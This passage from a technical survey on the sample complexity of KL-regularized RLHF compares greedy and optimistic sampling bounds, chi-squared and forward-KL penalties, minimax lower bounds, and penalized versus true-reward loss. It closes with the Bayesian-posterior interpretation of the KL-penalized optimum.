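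At larger β, the ratio bound is better than the coverage conditions it replaces. The earlier offline analysis without pessimism required D² log N/(βε) comparisons, where D² is the all-policy coverage measure. Greedy sampling replaces D² with e^{1/β}, which is smaller whenever β > 1/log D². Since D² is at least the number of features d, e^{1/β} is always smaller for a reward model with 1,280 features when β is above 0.14. The guarantee for greedy sampling also holds however poorly the reference model covers the feature space.

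The online bound is worse. At β = 0.1 its constant is 5 × 10¹⁰, so even if d_R and the logarithm were both 1, the bound would fall below the trivial regret of T only after 50 billion rounds. The researchers acknowledge the extra factor and leave open whether it is necessary. Their simulations use β = 1, 1/2 and 1/3, where e^{1/β} is at most about 20.

### Where greedy sampling really pays

The greedy policy's total loss can grow exponentially in 1/β. In the earlier problem, only one rare response, with reference probability e^{−1/(2β)}, earns a reward. Suppose the reward class contains only the true reward and a reward that is zero everywhere. Both fit the data equally well until a labeller sees the rare response. If the fit selects the zero reward during that time, the greedy policy is the reference model, and its penalized loss is about ½ in every round.

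The rare response first appears in a pair after about 74 rounds on average at β = 0.1 and after 11,000 at β = 0.05. An optimistic learner avoids this delay because the two candidate rewards disagree about the rare response, so it receives the full bonus. At β = 0.1, the policy then gives that response 99% of the time.

The factor in this example grows like e^{1/(2β)}, while the theorem allows for e^{2/β}. At β = 0.1 these are 148 and 490 million. For offline data, Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove that on some problems no method can avoid a coverage factor of up to e^{1/(4β)}, which is only 12 at the same β. Both 148 and 12 are far below 490 million, so most of the theorem's factor may come from the proof. The next section covers lower bounds like the one for offline data.

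There is also a reason to think that the exponential factor should not multiply log T. The following is a large-sample calculation like the earlier ones, not a theorem. Once the policy is close to π*, each comparison pairs a response from roughly π* with one from the reference model. The average of zzᵀ over such pairs is Σ* plus terms that can only increase it. After t comparisons the covariance of θ̂ is then at most (γtΣ*)⁻¹, and the expected loss in round t is at most about d/(2βγt). Summing over rounds gives

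$$\text{late-stage regret}\lesssim\frac{d}{2\beta\gamma}\,\log T .$$

With d = 100, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.197, this is about 2,500 log T, or 35,000 after a million rounds, for an average loss of 0.035 per round. The exponential term would then be a one-time loss, incurred while finding the good responses before the logarithmic phase begins. The proof multiplies log T by this term because it applies the worst-case ratio in every round, including late rounds in which π̂ and π* are nearly identical.

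Regret under the penalized loss keeps growing because small errors in the estimated reward gaps make π̂ choose each response slightly too often or too rarely. Kang attributes this growth to the randomness that the penalty builds into the policy. But π* is random too, and the penalized loss measures only the distance from π*, so a policy with exactly the right reward has zero regret however random it is. Kang's own measure of regret stays bounded because it counts only mistakes about the top-ranked response, and the errors cause no such mistakes as long as they don't change the ranking.

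### Penalties that need no coverage

The KL divergence is one member of a family. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence of a policy from the reference model is

$$D_f(\pi\|\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_0}\Big[f\Big(\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi_0(a|x)}\Big)\Big].$$

The function f(u) = u log u gives the KL divergence, and f(u) = (u − 1)²/2 gives the χ²-divergence. Zhao, Ji and colleagues study strongly convex functions, whose second derivative is at least some α > 0 everywhere. For χ², α is 1. The KL function isn't strongly convex because its second derivative, 1/u, falls towards zero as the ratio u grows.

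For strongly convex f, they fit the reward by least squares to data from the reference model and maximize the estimated reward minus β times D_f. There is no pessimism. The sample size is

$$n=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\log N}{\alpha\,\beta\,\varepsilon}\right),$$

with no coverage term of any kind. An appendix gives similar results for comparisons.

The proof can't use the Gibbs formula, because the best policy under another penalty need not have a closed form. Instead, the researchers treat the maximum of the penalized objective as a function of the reward. The loss of π̂ is the amount by which this function, at the true reward, lies above its tangent at the estimated reward. Strong convexity of the penalty limits how sharply the function can curve, which gives

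$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{1}{2\alpha\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\Delta^2].$$

The factor of ½, which their sketch omits, comes from the second-order expansion. The squared error is now averaged over the reference model's responses, which are the responses in the dataset, so no extra condition is needed to transfer the accuracy to another policy.

This also explains the factor e^{1/β} in the greedy sampling bound, which comes from the KL penalty's low curvature at large ratios. A Gibbs policy's ratio u never exceeds e^{1/β}, so the penalty's second derivative 1/u is at least e^{−1/β} over the range these policies can reach. Setting α = e^{−1/β} in the sample size above gives e^{1/β} log N/(βε), the sharper offline bound for greedy sampling.

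The marginal χ² penalty grows linearly with the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. At the optimal policy this ratio is max{0, (r − c)/β}, where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. For rewards between 0 and 1, the ratio is at most 1 + 1/β. At β = 0.1 this limit is 11, compared with about 22,000 under the KL penalty.

Reversing the order of the two policies has the opposite effect. The forward KL divergence, KL(π₀‖π), is the f-divergence with f(u) = −log u. It heavily penalizes abandoning responses that the reference model gives, but only lightly penalizes putting much more probability on a rare one. A direct calculation shows the difference in the earlier example, where a rare bad response has an overestimated reward.

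| Penalty | Largest possible ratio at β = 0.1 | Share of the bad response at β = 0.1 | Share at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| χ² | 11 | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| KL | 22,000 | 13% | 96% |
| Forward KL | unlimited | 80% | 90% |

Under the forward KL penalty, the share of the bad response is close to 1 − 2β no matter how rare the response was initially. A learner with this penalty would need pessimism or some other safeguard at any β below ½.

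Losses under the two penalties aren't directly comparable, because each penalty defines its own objective and best policy, and the same β doesn't mean the same strength of penalty. The χ² penalty is safer because it allows less change of any kind. If the rare response deserved a reward of 1, the best policy under the KL penalty at β = 0.1 would give it 13% of the time, and the best policy under χ² only 0.6%. Zhao, Ji and colleagues likewise attribute the missing coverage term to the stronger penalty, which keeps both π* and π̂ close to the reference model.

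## How many comparisons no method can do without

The sample sizes in the previous sections are upper bounds. Each shows that some method succeeds with that many comparisons, but a better method or proof might reduce the number. A lower bound for a class of problems shows that, for every method that uses too few comparisons, the class contains a problem on which the expected loss exceeds ε. The hard problem has to depend on the method, because a method that always returns the optimal policy of one particular problem needs no data on that problem. A lower bound therefore doesn't imply that most problems in the class are hard.

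### Two responses and an unknown gap

Suppose one prompt has two responses that the reference model gives equally often. One is better by a reward gap c, and the researcher doesn't know which. For small c, labellers prefer the better response with probability about 1/2 + c/4. After n comparisons, the first response has on average about nc/2 more votes if it is the better one than if it is the worse one, and the standard deviation of its vote count is about √n/2. At n = 1/c², the expected counts in the two cases are therefore one standard deviation apart, and even the best guess is wrong about 31% of the time.

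A policy that splits evenly between the responses loses β log cosh(c/(2β)), by the earlier formula. This loss is about c²/(8β) when c is well below β and close to c/2 when c is far above β. Liu shows that no policy has a smaller average loss over the two cases.

For a given n, the most harmful gap is about 1/√n, because much larger gaps show up in the votes and much smaller ones do little damage. With c = 1/√n, every method has an expected loss of at least about

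$$0.62\,\beta\,\log\cosh\!\Big(\frac{1}{2\beta\sqrt n}\Big)$$

in one of the two cases, where 0.62 is twice the 31% error rate.

| Comparisons | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0074 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| 10,000 | 0.000077 | 0.00074 | 0.0027 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000077 | 0.0000077 | 0.000074 |

At β = 0.1, a hundredfold increase in comparisons lowers the bound about a hundredfold. At β = 0.001, going from 100 to 10,000 comparisons lowers it only elevenfold, because the hidden gap is still larger than β. Solving for n, a loss of ε requires a number of comparisons of order

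$$\min\Big\{\frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon},\ \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\Big\}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon\,\max\{\varepsilon,\beta\}} .$$

The two expressions are equal at ε = β. For target losses above β, the penalty is too weak to help, and the problem is as hard as ordinary reward maximization.

### Many prompts at once

Zhao, Ye and colleagues extend this argument to M equally likely prompts, each with its own pair of responses, where the better response is unknown. Labels on one prompt give no information about the others, and each prompt gets about n/M comparisons, so the total number of comparisons required grows by a factor of M. There are 2^M possible reward functions, so log N is about 0.69M.

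Their Theorem 3.6 covers observed rewards and Theorem 4.6 covers comparisons. Both state that for any β < 1/4, any ε < 1/256 and any algorithm, there is a problem on which the algorithm needs at least

$$\Omega\Big(\min\Big\{\frac{\log N}{\beta\varepsilon},\ \frac{\log N}{\varepsilon^2}\Big\}\Big)$$

samples for a loss of ε. The conditions on β and ε keep the gap c below 1/4, where the estimates in the proof hold. The algorithm may choose responses adaptively, because every label on a prompt is nearly uninformative whichever responses the algorithm picks.

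The printed proof sets N = M, but the class has 2^M members. The theorem requires N = 2^M, so its statement in terms of log N is correct. The coverage measure D² equals M in this construction, which is of order log N. The theorems' O(N) bound on D² is therefore true but loose.

The lower bound matches the second stage of the two-stage method, which uses on the order of log N/(βε) comparisons when rewards lie in a fixed range. "Matches" leaves out constants, and here these are enormous. Take M = 100, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001:

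- The constant in the printed lower bound, 1/2048, gives about 490 samples.
- The two-response calculation above gives about 77,000 comparisons.
- A large-sample estimate for maximum likelihood, when every comparison is between the two different responses, gives 500,000.
- The constants in the proof for the two-stage method, in its version for observed rewards, give 1.6 billion.

For this problem, the true requirement is therefore probably between 77,000 and 500,000, and both published constants are far from it.

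### Coverage multiplies the offline requirement

In the construction above, the reference model gives both responses equally often. Suppose instead that it gives the second response with a small probability q, and that this response is better by about β log(1/q). The Gibbs policy then gives each response about half the time, so the penalized loss is as sensitive to errors as before. The largest ratio of π* to the reference model, C^{π*}, is about 1/(2q). Only a fraction of about 2q, or one in C^{π*}, of the comparisons in a fixed dataset contain both responses, so the dataset has to be C^{π*} times as large.

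Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove this in general for offline data with observed rewards. For any β below 1/(4 log 2) ≈ 0.36 and any C* between 2 and e^{1/(4β)}, every algorithm meets a problem with C^{π*} ≤ C* on which it needs

$$\Omega\Big(C^*\log N\cdot\min\Big\{\frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon},\ \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\Big\}\Big)$$

samples, provided ε is small enough. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* had shown only that the number of samples must be at least of order C^{π*}, without the factor 1/ε.

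Some upper limit on C* is unavoidable, since C^{π*} can't exceed e^{1/β}. The two-response calculation works up to about half of e^{1/β}. At β = 0.1 that is about 11,000, while the theorem only covers values up to 12. The theorem's narrower range probably comes from the construction used in its proof.

The sample size of Zhao, Ji and colleagues' pessimistic algorithm depends on the feature-based measure D²_{π*} in place of the C^{π*} in their lower bound, and neither measure bounds the other up to a constant. With S prompts and A responses per prompt, D²_{π*} is at most SA·C^{π*}. On problems where D²_{π*} is smaller than C^{π*}, the algorithm can succeed with fewer samples than the lower bound states. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that some hard problems exist.

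### The tight offline rate without features

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, close this gap for the case in which every prompt–response pair has its own unrelated reward. They write C* for the largest allowed C^{π*}. Up to logarithmic factors, the smallest worst-case loss that n observed rewards allow is

$$\frac{SAC^*}{\beta n}\ \text{ if }\ n\gtrsim\frac{SAC^*}{\beta^2},\qquad \sqrt{\frac{SAC^*}{n}}\ \text{ if }\ n\lesssim\frac{SAC^*}{\beta^2}.$$

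Both formulas equal β where the regimes meet, which is at about 300,000 samples for one prompt, 1,000 responses, C* = 3 and β = 0.1. The lower bounds require C* to be at most e^{1/(4β)} under a strong penalty and e^{1/(2β)} under a weak one. When n is below about SAC* log A, no method can guarantee a small loss.

The matching upper bound comes from the pessimistic algorithm of Zhao, Ji and colleagues, with a simpler penalty inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times a pair appears in the data. For this problem, their original analysis gave an upper bound on the sample size of order S²A²C*/(βε), and their lower bound, which used prompts with two responses, was of order SC*/(βε). The new analysis lowers the upper bound by a factor of SA and raises the lower bound by a factor of A, so both are of order SAC*/(βε).

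Under a strong penalty, the factor A appears because the policy has to spread its probability over many responses. A reward error of size c on one response adds only about c²/(βA) to the suboptimality, but errors on different responses add up. If the reference model is uniform, each response appears n/A times, so reward gaps of √(A/n) go undetected on a constant fraction of the responses, and the total suboptimality is of order A/(βn).

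A weak penalty needs a different construction. If a single response is best and the reference model is uniform, C^{π*} is already about A, so a lower bound cannot show a separate dependence on A. Ji and colleagues avoid this by making many responses equally good. For example, 600 of 900 equally likely responses might be bad and the other 300 tied for best. Without a penalty, a policy could always give the same good response, making it 900 times as likely as under the reference model. With any penalty, however weak, π* spreads over all 300, and each is at most 3 times as likely as under the reference model. Identifying a good response still takes many samples, because each response appears in only about one of every 900. The loss is of order √(A/n) even though C^{π*} is a small constant.

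### The tight online rate

For online learning, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, consider one prompt with K responses and a learner who observes a noisy reward in each of T rounds. Their lower bounds on the total penalized loss are of order

$$\frac{K}{\beta}\log\frac{\beta^2T}{K}\ \text{ if }\ \beta\ge\sqrt{K/T},\qquad \sqrt{KT}\ \text{ if }\ \beta\lesssim\sqrt{K/T},$$

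where the second omits a factor of log K near the boundary. With K = 1,000 and β = 0.1, the change comes at 100,000 rounds, when √(KT) and K/β are both 10,000.

The logarithm comes from adding up the losses of individual rounds. In round t, the learner can't yet detect gaps of about √(K/t), so it loses about K/(βt). Summing K/(βt) from t = K/β² to T gives (K/β) log(β²T/K). However, the hardest gap shrinks as t grows, so no single choice of c is hard in every round. Ji and colleagues therefore draw the rewards uniformly from an interval. For each t, the interval splits into pairs of rewards with the hardest gap for that round, so this one distribution over problems is hard in every round.

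The optimistic algorithm from the previous section, with a bonus based on how often the learner has tried each response, matches these bounds up to logarithmic factors. Its total loss is of order K(log T)²/β under a strong penalty and √(KT log T) under a weak one. The extra log T under a strong penalty is unexplained, though the researchers conjecture that it comes from requiring the guarantee to hold with high probability in all rounds at once. Neither bound is exponential in 1/β, so the factor e^{2/β} in the guarantee for greedy sampling is not inherent to the learning problem, at least when rewards are observed directly.

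In simulations with four responses and a million rounds, the largest regret over all tested reward gaps grew like √T without a penalty. With a penalty, its growth slowed over time, most of all at large β. This agrees with the theoretical crossover at K/β² rounds, which is 100 for β = 0.2 and a million for β = 0.002.

### Several steps

Liu extends the two regimes to tasks with several steps, in the setting described earlier, where the rewards are known and the learner draws N sampled transitions for every state–action pair. Let H be the effective number of steps. Up to logarithmic factors, the smallest worst-case loss is

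$$\min\Big\{\sqrt{\frac{H^3}{N}},\ \frac{H^3}{\beta N}\Big\}.$$

The hard problem is again a choice between two options, each leading to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step and ends with probability of order 1/H per step. N samples are too few to detect a difference between the two ending probabilities smaller than about 1/√(HN). A difference of that size changes the long-run value by about H² times as much, so a value gap of about √(H³/N) can go undetected. Substituting this gap for c in the two-response formula gives both regimes.

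The matching method estimates the transition probabilities and returns the optimal policy for those estimates, with no pessimism or optimism. It needs N to be at least of order H, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier analyses had H⁵ instead of H³ in the fast regime. The lower bound also applies to learners that choose where to sample, for ε up to order min{H, H²/β}. In simulations with H = 40 and four values of β, the worst-case loss stayed within a factor of 3.6 of the formula for N between 100 and 30 million.

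The H³ comes from returning to the same uncertain state many times, so one estimation error counts repeatedly. When Liu replaced each loop with a chain of distinct states, the constant grew like H^{2.06} instead of H^{3.07}. In ordinary RLHF, the next state is the text so far plus one token, so there are no transition probabilities to learn. The result is relevant to models that act in environments that react unpredictably.

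### What remains open for linear rewards and comparisons

None of these tight rates covers linear rewards fitted to comparisons, but the many-prompt construction gives a lower bound for some of them. Suppose the two responses to prompt x have features e_x and −e_x, where e_x has a 1 in position x and zeros elsewhere. The rewards are then linear in d = M features, with each weight equal to ±c/2. The weights satisfy the norm limit B if c√d ≤ 2B, which for d = 100, B = 1 and β = 0.1 holds for losses up to about 0.03. Under this condition, order d/(βε) comparisons are necessary in the fast regime. The two-stage method uses this many in its second stage, but its first stage takes at least order d²/β², which is larger unless ε is below β/d. No lower bound shows that the first stage needs that many.

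For weak penalties, a factor of d² may be unavoidable. The following is a rough calculation, not a published theorem. Suppose the reference model's responses to one prompt have features spread evenly over the unit sphere. Each of the d directions then receives a share 1/d of the information, so a parameter of length about d/√n can stay hidden. Missing it costs of order d/(βn) if its length is below βd, and of order d/√n otherwise. The requirement is then

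$$\min\Big\{\frac{d}{\beta\varepsilon},\ \frac{d^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big\},$$

with the crossover at ε = βd instead of β. The term d²/ε² agrees with the online bound of Xiong and colleagues in its dependence on d and ε. But at a fixed β and a small ε, their bound is far above d/(βε), and Ji and colleagues list it among those without a matching lower bound.

The slope constant γ and the factor e^B don't appear in any of the lower bounds, because the hard problems used to prove them have small reward gaps, where comparisons are most informative. An example suggests that a fixed dataset can't avoid such a factor entirely. Suppose the reference model gives a mediocre response A 99% of the time and two much better responses, B and C, 0.5% each. At small β, the optimal policy gives almost only B and C, so the learner needs to know which of them is better. But nearly all comparisons that include B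 or C pair it with A. If both are better than A by 5, labellers nearly always prefer them to A, and their votes provide little information about the difference between B and C. By the large-sample formula, estimating that difference takes about 28 times as many comparisons as it would if every pair were as informative as an evenly matched one. For a gap of 5, both e^B and 1/γ² are much larger than 28. A learner who can choose the pairs would compare B with C directly, so the example gives no lower bound for online methods.

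## Loss on the penalized objective and loss on the true reward

Nearly every upper or lower bound so far concerns the penalized loss, which includes a KL penalty for departing from the reference model. People who use the trained model see only its responses and may not care about the KL term.

Write V(π) for a policy's average true reward and K(π) for its average KL divergence from the reference model, so that J(π) = V(π) − βK(π). One can then measure the trained policy π̂ in three ways:

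- the penalized loss, J(π*) − J(π̂);
- the true-reward loss against π*, V(π*) − V(π̂);
- the true-reward loss against the best policy without a penalty, which always gives the response with the highest true reward.

These measures can rank the same policies differently, as in the earlier example, where the reference model gives two responses equally often, their true rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 0.5.

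| Estimate of the first reward | True reward of π̂ | Penalized loss | True-reward loss against π* | True-reward loss against the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact | 0.881 | 0 | 0 | 0.119 |
| 0.2 too high | 0.917 | 0.0034 | −0.036 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 too low | 0.832 | 0.0051 | 0.049 | 0.168 |

The overestimate produces a policy with a higher true reward than π*. That policy also diverges further from the reference model, and at β = 0.5 the extra divergence raises the penalty by 0.039, slightly more than the 0.036 gain in true reward.

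### Against π*, the loss is linear in the error

The path from π* to π̂ that gave the variance formula also gives the change in true reward. Along this path, the average of any fixed function of the response changes at a rate equal to its covariance with Δ, divided by β. Applying this to r* and integrating,

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)=-\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\int_0^1\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi_t}\big(r^*(x,a),\Delta(x,a)\big)\,dt .$$

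For small errors, the loss on the true reward is about −Cov(r*,Δ)/β, with the covariance taken under π*. This is linear in Δ, so halving the error only halves the loss. The loss is positive if the reward model underrates good responses relative to bad ones, and negative if it exaggerates their advantage. In the example, an overestimate of 0.2 gives a covariance of 0.021 and an approximate gain of 0.042. The exact gain is 0.036, and an underestimate of the same size gives an exact loss of 0.049.

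Unlike J, V isn't flat at π*, because π* gives up some reward to stay near the reference model. Shifting π* slightly towards higher-reward responses therefore raises V.

With linear rewards and e = θ̂ − θ*, the first-order loss is −θ*ᵀΣ*e/β, where Σ* is the within-prompt feature covariance under π*. Only one combination of the d errors matters. By the same large-sample calculation as before, with all pairs drawn from π*, the standard deviation of this loss over random datasets is at most

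$$\frac{s}{\beta\sqrt{2\gamma n}},$$

where s is the within-prompt standard deviation of the true reward under π*. The dimension d has dropped out. For β = 0.1, γ = 0.2, s = 0.1 and 125,000 comparisons, the limit is 0.0045, while the penalized loss for d = 100 is about 0.01. With a hundred times as many comparisons, the two figures are 0.00045 and 0.0001, so the linear term eventually dominates. Maximum likelihood is nearly unbiased in large samples, so to first order π̂ is about as likely to earn more than π* as to earn less.

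Pinsker's inequality, used earlier for inexact optimizers, turns the KL identity into a worst-case limit. If rewards lie in an interval of length R and π̂ has penalized loss L,

$$|V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)|\le R\sqrt{\frac{L}{2\beta}} .$$

For the two wrong estimates in the table, the limits are 0.058 and 0.071, compared with actual differences of 0.036 and 0.049. At β = 0.1 and R = 1, guaranteeing a true reward within 0.01 of π*'s requires a penalized loss of at most 0.00002. More generally, guaranteeing a true-reward loss of at most ε requires L ≤ 2βε²/R², which at the fast rate takes a number of comparisons proportional to 1/(β²ε²).

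*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) bounds both losses for the same estimator. Their method combines several reference models into one by multiplying powers of their probabilities, and ordinary RLHF is the case with a single reference model. Under KL-ball coverage, their bound on the penalized loss shrinks like 1/n. Their bound on the true-reward loss against π* is the same expression plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n. Of the four earlier analyses they list, three bound only the penalized loss and one bounds only the true-reward loss.

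### Against any other policy

A researcher may want to match a policy other than π*. Let π be any policy. Since π* maximizes J,

$$V(\pi)=J(\pi)+\beta K(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+\beta K(\pi)=J(\hat\pi)+L+\beta K(\pi).$$

J(π̂) is at most V(π̂), because the KL penalty is never negative. Therefore

$$V(\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\le L+\beta K(\pi).$$

The term βK(π) comes from training with a penalty, and more data do not reduce it. In the example, the best policy has K = log 2, so the inequality allows a loss of about 0.35 for each of the two wrong estimates. The actual losses are 0.083 and 0.168.

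For a language model, the policy that always gives the best response is not a useful comparison. If the reference model gives that response with probability 10⁻⁴⁰, K is 92, and at β = 0.1 the term βK is 9.2, far more than the whole range of rewards. A more sensible comparison is the reference model restricted to the best 1% of its own responses. The restriction multiplies the probability of each remaining response by 100, so K = log 100 = 4.6, and βK is 0.46 at β = 0.1 and 0.046 at β = 0.01. Best-of-8 sampling has K of at most 1.2, so βK is at most 0.12 at β = 0.1.

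### How the 1/ε² rate returns

Suppose the goal is a true-reward loss of at most ε against some policy with divergence K. The price βK must then be of order ε, so β must shrink along with the target. Setting β = ε/(2K) and L = ε/2 splits the allowance evenly, and the fast rate gives

$$n\approx\frac{\log N}{\beta L}=\frac{4K\log N}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

If K is above 1, β is now smaller than L, and the lower bounds show that the penalty gives no gain in this regime. The slow rate, log N/L² = 4 log N/ε², is then the smaller of the two.

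Liu makes the same calculation for tasks with H steps and a uniform reference policy over |A| actions. The penalized optimum lies within βH log|A| of the unpenalized one, so a target loss of ε on the true reward requires β ≈ ε/(H log|A|), and the sample size is again of order 1/ε². Ji and colleagues point out in their paper on online regret that earlier analyses of KL-penalized algorithms also gave sample sizes of order 1/ε² when they measured reward without the penalty, which is the statistical lower bound for that goal.

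Guarantees for methods that rely on a moderate β weaken the most on the true reward. The first stage of two-stage sampling takes D² log N/β² comparisons, which becomes 4K²D² log N/ε² when β = ε/(2K), so the coverage measure D² multiplies 1/ε² again. The guarantee for greedy sampling contains a factor of at least e^{1/β}. Coming within 0.1 of best-of-8 sampling would require β of about 0.04, which puts this factor in the tens of billions.

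We can also find the best β for a fixed dataset. If the variance of the reward error under π* is v/n, the penalized loss is about v/(2βn), and the sum v/(2βn) + βK is smallest at β = √(v/(2Kn)). At that β, the root-mean-square reward error is √(2K) times β. When K is above ½, the reward error therefore exceeds β, and the quadratic approximation behind the fast rate no longer holds.

### Why losses at different β are not comparable

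Each value of β defines its own objective and optimal policy. The next table uses the earlier example of two responses with rewards 1 and 0 to compare two policies that need no data. The reference model has a true reward of 0.5, and the policy that always gives the better response has a true reward of 1.

| β | True reward of π* | Penalized loss of the reference model | Penalized loss of always giving the better response |
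|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.012 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.22 | 0.063 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.43 | 0.000005 |

At β = 10, the untrained model has almost no penalized loss, while the policy with the highest possible reward has a large one. Below β = 0.72, the highest-reward policy has the smaller penalized loss of the two. A policy with a penalized loss of 0.01 at β = 10 therefore earns a true reward of only 0.50 to 0.55, whereas one with the same loss at β = 0.1 earns about 0.98. Ji and colleagues similarly remark that, under a strong penalty, an algorithm with logarithmic penalized regret need not have good ordinary regret.

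Dividing the loss on the penalized objective by β gives the KL divergence of π̂ from π*, which doesn't depend on the unit of reward. But π* is a different policy at each β, so the divided losses at different β are still measured against different policies.

### Whether the penalty is part of the goal

The fast rate is therefore useful only if the penalized objective matches what the researcher wants. Xiong and colleagues argue that it does, because a model should give varied responses and stay faithful to the original model.

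They illustrate this with a reference distribution made up of several Gaussian clusters in the plane, where the reward is a point's horizontal coordinate. The Gibbs policy keeps the shape of a cluster with horizontal variance s² and moves it to the right by s²/β. A moderate β moves the clusters a little and favors those on the right. As β goes to zero, the clusters move right without limit. Without the penalty, no best policy exists, so the true-reward loss against the best policy is undefined. Language models have finitely many responses of a given length, but a reward that keeps rising in some direction of feature space produces the same behavior on a smaller scale.

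Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, take the opposite view. They measure success by true reward alone, against any comparison policy, and treat the penalty as a device to stop the policy from overfitting an imperfect reward model. By that standard, they conclude that the KL penalty is too weak. They want the number of comparisons to depend on how well the data cover the comparison policy, measured by

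$$C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi_0(a|x)}\Big]\quad\text{(averaged over prompts)},$$

and they want this for all comparison policies at once. In particular, the trained policy should never be much worse than the reference model.

In the two-response problem from the lower bounds, suppose one response is better by 0.01 and the researcher still can't tell which after 10,000 comparisons, so the trained policy chooses each half the time. At β = 0.1, the penalized loss is 0.000125, while the true-reward loss is 0.00025 against π* and 0.005 against always giving the better response. The penalized loss is so small because π* gives the better response only 52.5% of the time, which gives up 0.00475 of reward by design. Part of the fast rate comes from this easier target, which hardly requires the learner to find small advantages.

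However, the fast rate isn't only an effect of lowering the standard. The exact version of the conversion inequality is

$$V(\pi)-V(\hat\pi)=L+\beta\big(K(\pi)-K(\hat\pi)\big)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*).$$

If π diverges from the reference model no more than π̂ does, the last two terms are at most zero, and V(π) − V(π̂) ≤ L. This bounds the difference in true reward, and it holds at the fast rate. A researcher can estimate K(π̂) by sampling, without labels. The remaining dispute is whether the comparison policy may diverge further from the reference model than the trained policy did. Someone who adjusts β to reach a chosen divergence, as Ziegler and colleagues sometimes did, has already decided that it may not.

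### Why a χ² penalty suits the stricter standard

Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one based on the χ²-divergence. A calculation that combines the conversion inequality with the earlier bound of Zhao, Ji and colleagues shows the advantage. With the χ² penalty as defined earlier, the divergence of π from the reference model is (C^π − 1)/2, and the penalized loss is at most the mean squared error on the reference model's responses, divided by 2β. Hence for every π

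$$V(\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\le\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\Delta^2]+\frac{\beta}{2}\,(C^\pi-1).$$

At the best β for a given π, the right side is √((C^π − 1)·E_{π₀}[Δ²]), which shrinks like 1/√n. The only coverage term in the bound is that of the comparison policy π. If π is the reference model restricted to its best 1% of responses, C^π is 100, so a mean squared error of 0.0001 gives a loss of at most 0.1.

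The same steps don't give such a bound with the KL penalty. L then depends on the error under the policies between π* and π̂. At the small β that this standard requires, those policies can produce a response e^{1/β} times as often as the reference model does.

Researchers can use a χ² penalty without a separate reward model. χPO, for example, mixes the χ² and KL penalties. This changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio with a function that grows faster at large ratios. Huang and colleagues, who introduced the method, prove that the required sample size depends only on C^π for the comparison policy. The rate is still 1/ε², as it must be when loss is measured on the true reward.

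### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

π* can also be defended without treating the KL term as a penalty. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the Gibbs formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, e^{r/β} as the evidence from the reward, and π* as the posterior. By the KL identity, maximizing J then means minimizing the policy's KL divergence from this posterior.

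Their main argument is that maximizing reward alone causes what they call distribution collapse, where the model gives only the top-scoring responses. This happens even if the reward is perfect and exploration is complete, so they regard it as a flaw in the objective. They concede that one might want only the single best output for translation or summarization, but reply that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that methods that use many samples often beat the single most likely output. They also point out that training without a KL term degenerates, whereas non-RL methods that minimize a divergence from π* work about as well as RLHF.

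Under the Bayesian reading, a researcher can fail by choosing the wrong posterior or by approximating the right one badly. Penalized loss measures only the approximation error. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β, which determines how much weight the evidence gets.

They also mention an unexplained 2022 finding by Bai and co-authors that expected reward rises roughly in proportion to √K during RLHF training. Gibbs policies behave this way when the rewards of the reference model's responses are normally distributed. If the standard deviation is s, the Gibbs policy gains s²/β in average reward and has K = s²/(2β²), so the gain is s√(2K). The finding would follow if the policies during training resembled Gibbs policies with a gradually falling β.

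The Bayesian interpretation is less attractive when outcomes are random, because conditioning on a good outcome favors risky responses. Suppose a response earns 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. Its average reward is 0.01, but at β = 0.1 exact conditioning treats it like a response with a guaranteed reward of 0.54. Liu shows that for tasks in a random environment, learning the exact posterior can take a number of samples exponential in H/β. The KL-penalized optimum doesn't favor risk in this way, because it keeps the environment's probabilities fixed and uses average rewards. In ordinary RLHF, where each response has a fixed reward, the exact posterior and the KL-penalized optimum are the same.

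### Whether the prior should count

Calling the reference model a prior invites the question of whether it deserves to be one. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that it doesn't, and that π* is a biased target even when the reward model is perfect. They want the trained model to give responses in the proportions in which people prefer them, which under the Bradley–Terry model means in proportion to e^r. For two responses a and b, the Gibbs policy gives odds of

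$$\frac{\pi^*(a|x)}{\pi^*(b|x)}=\frac{\pi_0(a|x)}{\pi_0(b|x)}\;e^{(r^*(x,a)-r^*(x,b))/\beta}.$$

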